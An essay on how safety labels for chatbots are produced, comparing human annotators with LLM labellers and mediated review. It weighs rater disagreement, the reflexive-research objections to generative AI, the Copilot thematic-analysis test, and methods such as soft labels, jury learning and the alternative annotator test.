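*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that the distressed user is a different case from the pipe bomb, even though clinicians train for such conversations and companies have policies on them. Three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 LLM answers about mental health on eight criteria. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical ratings on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the safety rules are clearer for suicide and self-harm and clinical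 guidelines prescribe less for ADHD.

The study attributes the disagreement to each psychiatrist's coherent clinical philosophy, including how much risk they would tolerate and how directive they thought a model should be. With only three psychiatrists, one unusual rater could account for much of the disagreement. Like alpha, the measure would also produce a low score from even small differences between raters if most of the answers were of similar quality. Still, the three psychiatrists clearly did not apply a single standard, despite a shared rubric and similar training.

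Companies still adopt a single standard. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced answers that fell short of its "desired behavior" by 65–80%. OpenAI had to decide what ChatGPT should do before it could calculate that percentage. A developer can reasonably reply that someone must choose a standard even where clinicians differ, because a chatbot has to answer somehow. That justifies choosing one, but it doesn't show that a psychiatrist who would have chosen differently is wrong. When an LLM replaces human annotators, the label records only whether the answer met the company's standard. If the LLM only suggests labels to human annotators, a psychiatrist may mistake that standard for settled clinical opinion.

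### Argument 2: what a model discards that a majority vote did not

Argument 2 is that reconciling coders discards readings that carry information. Developers of safety datasets were discarding such readings long before they used LLMs as labellers. A majority vote on the joke removes the four "safe" votes as completely as a single "unsafe" label from a model does. A developer who has always published only majority labels can fairly ask how replacing human labellers with an LLM makes the data worse.

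One difference is that the ten labels exist before the vote, so the dataset maker can keep them, publish them or return to them years later, as researchers have done with DICES. When one model labels the joke, there is no dissent to recover. This is a loss only if someone would have kept the ten labels, and many dataset makers don't keep them.

A second difference appears when one model labels many datasets. Suppose four people in ten consider a certain kind of joke safe, and ten dataset makers each ask five randomly chosen people about one such joke. The chance that at least three of the five say "safe" is 32%, so about three of the ten datasets will label their joke safe, which is the minority view. If the same model labels all ten jokes and always says "unsafe", none of the datasets will include the minority view.

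Those three "safe" labels are due to chance, and they don't show who held the minority view or why. But a classifier trained on all ten datasets would at least learn that such jokes receive mixed labels, while one trained on the model's labels would learn that they are plainly unsafe. Labelling with a single model can therefore remove the minority view from the whole collection, whereas majority voting removes it only within individual items.

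Mediation can lose a reading even earlier. In the invented interview about depression, coder B formed a different view before giving way, but an anchored labeller may never form one. Replacement is at least easier to recognise, because when a dataset maker reports that a model assigned the labels, readers can tell that the labels are not human opinions.

Discarding disagreement loses less in the pipe bomb case than in the distressed user case. A lone "safe" vote on the pipe bomb is probably a slip, and the dataset is better without it. For the distressed user, suppose three psychiatrists rate the chatbot's answer 1, 3 and 5 out of 5. The average is 3, which matches one psychiatrist's view and misrepresents the other two. The developer most needs to know the reason for the 1, perhaps that the chatbot never asked about suicidal plans. If a model replaces the psychiatrists, the developer won't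 learn that reason unless the model happens to raise the same point.

Advocates of mediation reply that a model can add readings as well as remove them. *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) describes a study in which researchers used AI to analyse 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions. The human analysts had wrongly dismissed a pupil's personal anecdote, but the AI counted it as evidence for an argument, and the disagreement made the analysts reconsider what counts as reasoning. Goh, who runs an AI platform for qualitative research, gives only this one instance from the study, so the paper can't show how often such disagreements help.

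The reply is sound in principle, and it also applies to the joke, since a model might recognise a coded insult that every labeller had missed. But the researchers in Goh's example could learn from the disagreement only because they had already formed a view that differed from the AI's. A labeller who sees the AI's suggestion before deciding may adopt it instead of forming their own interpretation.

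### Argument 3: agreement among judges with a common source

The warning that shared training can produce agreement without accuracy applies almost unchanged to LLM labelling. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes, yet several safety datasets accept an item because most or all of the models agreed on it.

In the pipe bomb case, a user might present the request as a scene for a novel, and three models with similar training might all pass it. An explosives specialist can tell the developer whether the chatbot's answer would help someone build the device. For the distressed user, a developer could in principle learn whether people who received such answers later got help, though not from labels alone. The only outside check on a descriptive label for the joke is to ask more people. Agreement among models is therefore least informative for the joke, where a developer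 may be most tempted to rely on it.

In mediation, the common source is the suggestion. If the three psychiatrists had all seen the same suggested ratings, their intraclass correlation might have risen above 0.40, and a company could have reported that its experts now met the usual minimum. Without the suggestion, each psychiatrist might still have given their original rating. The company would also be tempted to cite the higher score as proof both that its reviewers were reliable and that its model agreed with experts.

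Defenders of LLM labelling can reply that people share training too. Human labellers study the same guidelines and often come from the same country or crowdsourcing platform, so argument 3 also counts against every human "gold label". Liu and colleagues saw an example of this when an outside expert decided that a human team had learned to apply some codes wrongly. The reply is logically correct, and agreement among human labellers doesn't prove accuracy either.

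But a dataset maker has more control over what human labellers have in common. It can recruit labellers from another country, leave out the training session or ask members of the religion about the joke. Replacing one company's model with another's helps much less, since Kohli found that models from different companies shared nearly as many errors as models from the same one. Dataset makers can still use agreement between models to sort items for review, as long as they don't report it as accuracy.

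### Argument 4: who answers for a label

Braun and Clarke complain that an agreement score can hide the analyst's responsibility for an interpretation. With safety labels, the practical question is who has to defend a label when someone challenges it. A member of the religion might ask why a company's filter allows the joke. If a person labelled the joke, that person judged it, even if the company never recorded who they were. If a model labelled it, responsibility is spread among the people who wrote the policy, wrote the prompt, trained the model and decided to use its labels, and perhaps none of them read the joke.

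Supporters of replacing crowd workers with LLMs can point out that accountability was already weak. Crowd workers are usually anonymous, and a company can seldom ask one of them to explain a label from two years ago. With an LLM, the company can record the exact model, prompt and policy and rerun the labelling, which helps anyone investigating a mistake. However, this record does not provide a person who will defend the label or change it.

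Some researchers object that nobody can fully inspect how a model reaches its answer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (2025), a position paper, advises against using generative AI in qualitative research, partly because of this opacity. De Paoli (2025) replies in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* that people trust many things whose workings they don't know, such as aeroplanes.

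The comparison is useful, but it supports argument 4 at least as much as it rebuts it. Passengers can trust an engine they don't understand partly because manufacturers, airlines and inspectors are accountable for it. A safety label from an opaque model could deserve similar trust if an identifiable organisation tested the model, published its error rate and accepted complaints.

Mediation may not solve the problem, even though it puts a person's name on the label, because a psychiatrist who reviews hundreds of suggested labels may end up responsible for judgements that the model largely shaped. If the answer to the distressed user later turns out to be harmful, the record will show that an expert approved it. Unless the company kept the model's suggestion, nobody will be able to tell from the record that the expert saw "safe" before deciding.

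OpenAI's phrase "desired behavior" is better in this respect than an appeal to expert consensus, because it makes clear that the standard is the company's own. People who disagree therefore know whom to challenge.

### Writing the policy and applying it

In all three cases, the most contestable decisions come before any labelling. Someone has to decide whether the ban on bomb instructions covers a novelist, whether a joke about a dominant religion counts the same as one about a persecuted minority, and whether a chatbot may leave out a helpline number when the user asks it to. These decisions resemble the choice of codes in the depression study, where no code covered the mother's pride, so even perfect agreement could not have recovered it. The reflexive objection is therefore stronger against how companies write policies than against how labellers apply them.

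In Braun and Clarke's terms, "jokes about religion" is a topic rather than a meaning. A policy writer who interviewed believers might learn that they laugh at jokes about their food and clothing but are hurt by jokes that treat them as foreigners in their own country. A rule based on that finding would separate two kinds of joke that fall under the same topic.

Reflexive analysis suits such interviews. The company can then turn the finding into a rule, test whether labellers apply it consistently and measure their agreement.

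The two stages are not completely separate, because no policy covers everything. When human labellers meet a joke that the policy doesn't cover, they may ask a supervisor, and they will probably give it different labels. Either the question or the disagreement shows the policy writer the gap. A model asked only for a label will usually supply one, and will often label the next thousand similar jokes the same way, which in effect extends the policy without anyone deciding to. Disagreement among several models may reveal the gap, unless they all fill it in the same way.

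Mediation hides gaps in the rules less completely, since a reviewer can still object. But the reviewer has to notice that a rule is unclear even when a confident label makes it look clear. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught only 31% of the suggestions that broke the written definitions.

If an LLM also drafts the policy, arguments 3 and 4 become stronger. The same assumptions could shape both the policy and the labels, so close agreement between them would prove little, and it would be harder to say who made the underlying choice.

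### The open letter against generative AI

Some reflexive researchers go beyond the four arguments and maintain that only a person can interpret. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* is an open letter making this case, from 419 experienced qualitative researchers in 32 countries. Tanisha Jowsey wrote it with Virginia Braun, Victoria Clarke, Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine, and *Qualitative Inquiry* published it online on December 18, 2025. Fine had helped to introduce the distinction between small q and Big Q research in 1987.

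The letter gives three grounds. The first is that generative AI can't make meaning, because it predicts text statistically and understands neither language nor the world. The second is that reflexive analysis is a human practice that needs a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", someone who interprets from a particular place in society and examines how it affects the interpretation. The signatories therefore reject AI at every phase of reflexive analysis, including initial coding. The third is harm to the environment and to the workers who filter toxic content for AI companies. *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) quotes the letter's acknowledgement that this ground is more ethical than methodological.

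For someone who cared only about the workers, the third ground could be a reason to use LLMs more in safety labelling. Safety labellers do much the same work as people who filter toxic content, and replacing them with a model spares them from reading it. They would not be spared entirely, because models still learn partly from human labels. A system that sends only difficult items to people could also leave reviewers with a higher concentration of disturbing ones.

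The first two grounds would exclude mediation as well as replacement. If a researcher's own engagement with the data is the method, an AI's suggested codes interfere with it even if the codes are good. Evidence on anchoring gives this position some practical support. In Choi and colleagues' study, for example, all four policy experts agreed with GPT-4 more when they could see its suggestions.

### Four replies from 2026

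*Qualitative Inquiry* published at least four replies between February and June 2026. The first, *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes categorical rejection, and the other three look for conditions under which researchers could use AI.

In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) compare generative AI to the software that many qualitative researchers already use to organise their coding. They consider generative AI a legitimate support for reflexive work if the researcher stays in close control. They warn that rejecting it entirely could isolate qualitative research from developments elsewhere.

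*Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)* (Glessmer, 2026) summarises a separate paper in which Nguyen-Trung and Friese go further and question whether an LLM should code at all. They argue that coding helps people because they can't hold a whole set of interviews in memory, and that a model isn't limited in the same way. They propose that the researcher instead question the material in conversation with the model, which can provide quotations, summaries and contrasting views. The researcher still decides what these mean and why they matter. Glessmer likes the idea of using the model to search for half-remembered quotations but distrusts its summaries, which may sound plausible enough for a researcher in a hurry to accept.

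Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's core concerns about meaning, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm, but thinks they don't justify rejecting every use of AI. Greenhalgh thinks the debate should be about epistemic authority, or who has the final say over what counts as knowledge. An analysis led by AI differs from one led by a person who uses AI for some of the work.

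In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer object that "generative AI" covers many different models, including open ones that researchers can configure. They propose "technological reflexivity", which means examining how the tool and the researcher's choices in using it shape the analysis. A researcher might analyse part of the data without the model for comparison, record every prompt, or ask the model for competing interpretations of a passage.

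These last three replies disagree with the letter about mediation, but they leave the final judgement with a person and so don't defend replacement in reflexive research. Their case depends on researchers being able to stay in control while using suggestions. Anchoring is a problem for that case because people who defer to a suggestion may believe they are judging for themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison with an unaided analysis is the best answer to this problem, since it could reveal a shift the researcher hadn't noticed.

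Goh's reply is weaker on this point. It cites 96% agreement between AI and expert analysts in the study of schoolchildren, and 92% in another project. The signatories don't accept agreement as a measure of good reflexive analysis, so high scores don't answer their objection. Nguyen-Trung and Friese, who favour using AI, make the same criticism of researchers who offer agreement scores as proof that AI works.

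### The Copilot test and De Paoli's rerun

Two studies tested LLMs on thematic analysis. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, looked for health studies from before 2022 with published analyses and data, and found five. In September 2024 they gave each dataset to Microsoft's chatbot Copilot with a single prompt to read and code the material, develop four to eight themes, count the participants behind each theme and supply quotations, within 800 words. Copilot finished in about one to two minutes.

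Across the five reports, 33 of Copilot's 58 quotations did not exist in the data. Fourteen of the 22 accurate quotations came from one dataset, and three-quarters of the quotations from the other four were invented. Copilot took most of its material from the first two or three pages of the datasets, although some were more than 150 pages long, and it never gave the number of participants who raised a theme.

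The researchers also failed to trace about 15% of the quotations in the original human analyses, partly because one team had published only 15 of its 54 interviews. In November 2025 they corrected two supplementary tables and a figure, but not the results in the article itself.

Jowsey and colleagues report little overlap between Copilot's themes and the human ones. But two of the five human analyses examined how social and cultural contexts shaped people's language, which Copilot wasn't prompted to do. The researchers found Copilot's themes reasonably similar to those from the other three analyses. They acknowledge that they tested only one general-purpose tool and that better prompting might have improved the results.

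De Paoli argues that the design made failure likely, because Copilot received too much text and too many tasks at once and was judged on its first attempt. He reran the analysis on one of the five datasets, a set of interviews about being a parent with traits of borderline personality disorder. Twelve parents and 21 practitioners had taken part in the original study.

| | Copilot test | De Paoli's rerun |
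|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Copilot, September 2024 | GPT-4o, December 2025 |
| Text supplied for coding | Whole dataset at once | One interview at a time |
| Steps | All in one prompt | Coding, merging duplicate codes and forming themes in turn |
| Themes | 8, all about parents | 8 for parents, 6 for practitioners |
| Quotations checked | 8 | 21 of 273 |
| Quotations traced to the data | 1, reworded | 21, of which 4 were shortened |

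The rerun is good evidence against concluding from the Copilot test that LLMs can't produce a usable thematic analysis. Even if De Paoli's sample was random, up to about 13% of the 273 quotations could be invented, but that is far below Copilot's rate. Some of the shortened quotations may be less faithful than De Paoli suggests. In the example he prints, GPT-4o dropped the middle of a practitioner's sentence without marking the gap, which the Copilot researchers would probably have counted as a modified quotation. De Paoli also changed the model, the software and the procedure together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

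De Paoli asks whether a person and a model together can produce a good enough analysis, and thinks that only experiments can answer this. He doesn't claim that GPT-4o matched the original researchers. In his view, critics who say in advance that a machine could never interpret are making a philosophical assumption. Much of the letter's first ground is open to that criticism. The second ground instead defines reflexive analysis as something a positioned researcher does. Experiments on the quality of a model's themes couldn't refute that definition, though people may still ask why it should govern their work.

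The rerun may have missed some detail about how the parents cope. The original researchers had a sub-theme about putting up a façade as a way of coping. De Paoli matched the broader theme it belonged to with three of GPT-4o's, including "Coping Mechanisms and Strategies". That heading could cover almost anything a parent does to cope, while "façade" describes one way these parents do it. But De Paoli made the match himself, mainly from the labels, and the codes under the heading may have been more specific.

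*Evaluating Microsoft Copilot in qualitative health research* reports a similar limit. Copilot's analysis was very close to the manual one on what people said openly, but it lacked nuance on what they implied.

For safety labelling, Copilot's reliance on the opening pages matters more than the invented quotations, since a label needs no quotation. A distressed user may mention suicide only at the end of a long conversation, and a tool that relies on the opening could miss it. The tools in both studies are now old, and newer models may handle long texts much better. A developer can check a model for this problem by placing the same disclosure early in some test conversations and late in others, then comparing the labels.

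### Whether a safety label needs a positioned human

Labelling needs interpretation in the ordinary sense, because a person or model has to work out that "unalive" means "kill", or that a question about fertiliser is really about explosives. The letter's signatories use the word in a stronger sense, to mean what a researcher with a particular history makes of the data and takes responsibility for. Braun and Clarke apply this even to purely descriptive analysis, because they think a researcher always reads data through social, cultural and political lenses.

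Even if they are right, and a crowd worker who labels the pipe bomb request is interpreting too, the worker's standpoint doesn't help with this task. The company rightly wants workers with opposite politics to give the same label. The case required positioned judgement earlier, when someone decided what to ban and what exceptions to allow. Applying that policy to a clear request doesn't need interpretation in the letter's sense, so the letter gives no reason to keep a person in the task.

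A descriptive label for the joke needs a positioned human, in this case a believer. Even if a model understood the joke as well as any believer and could predict exactly how each of them would label it, its labels would still be predictions. Those predictions would be enough for a developer who only wants to know how many people object, but one who wants to say that believers were consulted has to ask them before showing them what the model predicts.

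The case of the distressed user is the closest to reflexive research. A psychiatrist draws on years of work with patients to judge whether the request to leave out the number is a wish to be heard or a way of refusing help. The three psychiatrists who disagreed were using their different experience much as Braun and Clarke want researchers to use theirs. Yet the developer has to choose how the chatbot should answer. The developer would make the best use of the psychiatrists' knowledge by asking them to explain their judgements while it writes the policy. A model could then apply the policy to routine answers, and psychiatrists could judge a sample of those answers before seeing the model's labels.

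## Labelling methods that keep disagreement on record

A developer can consult dissenting labellers only if someone recorded their dissent. Some methods record only that people disagreed, while others also record who disagreed or why. Fuller records cost more and require more from the people who supply them.

### Asking labellers where a judgement comes from

Arzberger and colleagues developed reflexive annotating, which adapts reflexive researchers' habit of examining their own standpoint to crowd work. Thirty workers first named their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how each had helped or hindered them. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for skincare. After rereading both, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each passage with the relevant parts of their background and wrote a short explanation.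 Five of the workers later gave one-hour interviews.

Workers considered different parts of their background relevant to different texts. One Black woman tagged gender in the job advertisement, because it mentioned a male-dominated executive team, and ethnicity in the skincare advertisement, which she thought treated darker skin as inferior. A dataset that listed only her demographic details would not show which ones mattered to each judgement. Another worker rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed on rereading that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. The tags were less reliable than the explanations. For example, the same worker wrote that the skincare advertisement might make people on low incomes feel excluded, but tagged the passage with gender.

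Some workers found the exercise upsetting. One said childhood memories of fitting in could be "a little bit emotional", another felt guilty about being privileged, and a third hesitated to share personal details until reassured about the data. Others wrote almost nothing. Arzberger and colleagues interpret the shortest answers, such as the single word "Women", as a decision to hold back, though some of these workers may have been in a hurry. The researchers also warn that someone could combine the recorded details to identify a worker.

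The workers took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, or about £2.40 per person per text. Ten labels per item would cost about £24, although longer sessions would spread the cost of the opening exercises over more texts. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases.

The study shows that crowd workers can give reasons of this kind, but nobody labelled the texts without the exercises, so it can't show whether reflection changed the ratings. Asking about ethnicity and gender first may also have prompted workers to mention them. The researchers wrote both texts to raise questions of gender discrimination. Only one worker was Asian, and no one trained a model on the results.

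### Releasing every label and training on the split

A cheaper option is to publish each person's label under an anonymous identifier. Bazaid and Zubiaga did this in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) for 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, the same three native speakers judged whether each comment was sexist, so other researchers can see who tends to dissent and about what.

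Three labels per item still miss much of the disagreement. If 60% of people would call a joke unsafe, three random labellers will all agree 28% of the time, and the joke will then look uncontested.

Developers can also use the individual labels in training. A classifier estimates the chance that an item is unsafe, and training moves its internal score in proportion to the gap between that estimate and the target. Six people in ten called the first section's joke about a religious group unsafe, so the majority label sets the target at 100% and the soft label sets it at 60%.

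| Classifier's current estimate of "unsafe" | Gap under the majority label | Gap under the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +70 points | +30 points |
| 60% | +40 points | 0 |
| 90% | +10 points | −30 points |

Training on the majority label pushes the classifier's predicted probability that the joke is unsafe towards 100%, while training on the soft label pushes it towards 60%. A developer who blocks everything above 50% would block the joke in both cases, so the soft label changes the outcome only if the developer sets a different threshold or treats middling scores differently.

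The contrast between majority voting and soft labels is weaker across a whole dataset with few labels per item. If three people label each of many similar jokes, about 35% of the majority votes will come out "safe" by chance, so the classifier will still learn a probability close to 65% for the other label. Majority voting exaggerates agreement most when many people label each item, which is also when soft labels are most accurate.

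*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two targets on language inference, politeness ratings and ambiguous photographs. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on language inference and made no significant difference on the other two tasks. They also brought the classifiers' estimates closer to the human split on all three. The paper gives the average improvement as 32%, but its results show 32% for the photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for language inference, which average about 20%. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, soft-label training also fit annotators' labels more closely, with a divergence of 0.36 instead of 0.57.

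The evidence from hate speech is less encouraging. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained three classifiers to label posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The third learned to predict the labels of 106 labellers separately and averaged the predictions.

| Training target | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on split posts | Confidence when wrong about hateful versus offensive |
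|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Soft label | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Each labeller separately | 83% | 55% | 50% |

Accuracy here means matching the majority, so a classifier that predicted a minority reading was marked wrong. The lower confidence could help a developer find posts that need human review. But the researchers report confidence only for errors, and a classifier that was less confident about everything would produce the same figures.

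Bazaid and Zubiaga found that soft labels made classifiers match the annotators more closely on contested comments but less closely on unanimous ones. Safety developers should check for this trade-off, because a classifier that is unsure about a request for bomb instructions could be dangerous. Neither soft labels nor separate predictions for each annotator reliably identified which new comments people would dispute. A classifier may therefore treat a new contested item as clear, even though its training data records the disagreement.

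A soft label also leaves out who disagreed. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a compromise in which developers group annotators who tend to agree and train on each group's labels. This outperformed both majority labels and a separate model for every annotator, and it needed fewer models than the per-annotator approach. All these methods require several human labels per item. Singh and colleagues accept the expense and recommend collecting multiple labels by default for contested judgements, including those about safety.

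### Choosing a jury of predicted labellers

Jury learning lets a developer decide whose judgements count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model using 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model predicts how each person in the pool would rate a new comment, based on the comment's text, the person's earlier ratings and their demographic details.

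The developer then describes a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. It also reports how many juries would have decided differently.

On ratings from 0 to 4, the predictions for individuals were wrong by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. A version given people's demographic groups but not their individual histories was wrong by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from the individual histories, which fits the weak demographic effects in DICES. The error for Black annotators fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

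Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of them. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as high in these juries as among the original annotators. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, mostly divisive ones. But the model differed as well as the mix of people, so some of the 14% may not result from the moderators' choices.

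An obvious objection to jury learning is that it leaves the value choice to the developer, who decides how many jurors come from each group. Suppose every believer objects to the joke, as does one in five other people. If four of the twelve jurors are believers, 47% of the predicted votes are "unsafe" and the joke passes. Replacing one of the other jurors with a believer raises that share to 53%, and the joke fails.

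Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer could exclude a relevant group or choose racist jurors. They also warn that a platform might blame the jury for its own decisions, and insist that the organisation remains accountable. In defence of their method, they argue that ordinary majority voting also has a jury, a hidden one made up of whoever happened to label the comments. In their dataset, that jury was 74% White. They recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try alternatives. Their program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a verdict, which would show whether the verdict depends on a single juror.

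This is a good answer to the charge that jury learning introduces a value choice, since the choice existed already, but it does not show that the developer is the right person to make it. The jurors also never read or discuss the new comment, because the model predicts their responses. If a new insult resembles nothing they have rated, the model may predict that they would all accept it when the real people would disagree. The method also requires developers to store personal details about annotators, which creates a privacy risk.

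### Sending people the items on which models disagree

Developers can save human effort by having several models label everything and asking people to review the conflicts. Nakamura and colleagues propose refining the codebook first. People apply it to a small random sample and fix its unclear parts. Several models then label more texts, and people study the texts the models label differently, revising the codebook until clearer wording no longer helps. The models label the full collection only after these revisions.

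The method can still miss items that people disagree about when the models agree, as Liu and colleagues found in their study of teachers' messages. Nakamura and colleagues call disagreement among models an imperfect proxy for ambiguity, and add a random human check to correct for this.

Suppose models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 chatbot answers. People check a random 500, made up of 50 disputed answers and 450 on which the models agreed. They find that 40 of the 50 and 18 of the 450 are truly contested. Each checked answer represents 20 in the full set, so an estimated 800 of the disputed answers are contested, as are 360 of the others, which a developer relying on the models alone would have missed.

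The check shows how many such answers exist but identifies only 18 of them, so the other 342 or so keep their single label. People would review 1,450 answers instead of 10,000, and the developer would at least know how much disagreement the labels leave out.

The result also depends on who checks the labels. Nakamura and colleagues have researchers judge whether a second label is defensible, and advise them to mark a text as ambiguous when in doubt. That works when a rule is unclear, but one researcher might not see why believers object to the joke, so the random sample should go to several people, including some believers.

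### Testing whether a model may replace people

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares, for each item, how well the model and that person agree with the others. Ties count in favour of both. The model "wins" against a person if a statistical test shows that it does at least nearly as well, and it passes if it wins against at least half the people.

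What counts as "nearly" depends on an allowance for the cost of human labour. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, so a model can trail an expert by almost 20 percentage points and still win the comparison. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models they tried passed with some form of prompting. But the allowance largely determined the result. In an analysis of four of the models, nearly all failed on every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05, and nearly all passed on every dataset when it was above 0.3.

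In one dataset, experts judged answers to questions from queer teenagers on ten qualities, including sensitivity and completeness. Every model passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four others. A developer should therefore test each type of judgement separately.

The test works against minority readings. Suppose three people label the joke "unsafe", "unsafe" and "safe", and the model says "unsafe". When the test leaves out the dissenter, the model matches both remaining people and the dissenter matches neither. When it leaves out either of the others, the model and that person tie. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model which always gives the majority label gets the highest possible score. If several models all give that label when people are divided, they can all pass, and the result won't show the division.

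This test is reasonable for prescriptive labels, such as the label on a request for bomb instructions, and it needs only a few hundred human labels. It is poor for descriptive labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to sensitive annotators or to items that only one person flagged, but someone has to choose the weights, much as a developer chooses a jury.

Guerdan and colleagues propose a way to score models without treating every dissenting label as an error. A developer separates clear test items from contested ones and reports a range of scores. If a model matches the majority on 76 of 80 clear items and 12 of 20 contested ones, its ordinary score is 88%, but its true score could be as high as 96% if both labels are defensible for every contested item. Developers can sort the items by agreement among either people or models. Sorting by agreement among models would put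 items that only people dispute in the clear group, where a minority reading would again count as an error.

### When the system has to answer or refuse

A chatbot asked for the joke must either tell it or decline, however well its developer records disagreement. There is a strong case for making that decision consistently. If one randomly chosen labeller decided each request, two users who asked for the same joke would get different treatment 48% of the time. Neither user could predict what the rule required, so neither could follow or challenge it, and the one who was refused would have a fair complaint.

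Applying one rule consistently by machine can also spare workers most of the exposure to hateful posts. Collecting ten human labels for each of 100,000 such posts would require a million readings. Muhumuza and colleagues want members of targeted communities to label hateful posts, but acknowledge that repeated exposure to slurs and threats harms them. They ask for at least fair pay, voluntary participation, clear warnings and mental health support.

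Bazaid and Zubiaga found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra too often labelled religious advice about modest dress as sexist, even when it was given the annotators' definition of sexism. A filter with this fault would apply the same standard to everyone, but most of its mistakes would affect the people who write such advice.

The simplest consistent system uses a single threshold, blocking anything that more than a set share of people would object to. A threshold of 50% would block the joke, while 70% would allow it. Such a rule is easy to apply and treats identical requests the same way. But the share of people who object is a poor guide to how much harm an answer could do, since most people may miss a dangerous error in medical advice. The rule also disadvantages small groups. If believers are 5% of the population and all object, along with one in five other people, only 24% object in total, below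 either threshold.

Different rules for different communities would give small groups more say. Gordon and colleagues imagine a news site whose members agree on a jury and give four of its seats to women when an article is about women's rights. This approach suits a forum that people choose to join and whose members mostly bear the consequences of its rules. It suits a general chatbot less well, because the company would have to guess which community a user belongs to, people who share a religion disagree among themselves, and bomb instructions endanger people outside the community that permits them. Arzberger and colleagues also warn that adapting models to people's values could lead to large-scale profiling.

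The remaining option is to publish one policy that applies to everyone and record the dissent. The company keeps a record of how the labellers split, their reasons and, where they consent, their relevant background. For the joke, the record might show that the policy forbids it, that four of the ten labellers considered it safe, and that two of those four were believers who found it affectionate.

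For a general chatbot, this seems the best of the three. It keeps equal treatment and predictable rules, and it gives policy writers evidence for changing a rule that works badly. It also needs far fewer readings of hateful text, because the company can collect dissent on a sample. Ten people labelling 500 contested items would produce 5,000 readings instead of a million. But it doesn't change the outcome for people who lose under the policy, and a company could collect their objections and ignore them. Ignoring them would be harder if the policy stated in advance how much dissent would force a review and who would have to publish a reply.
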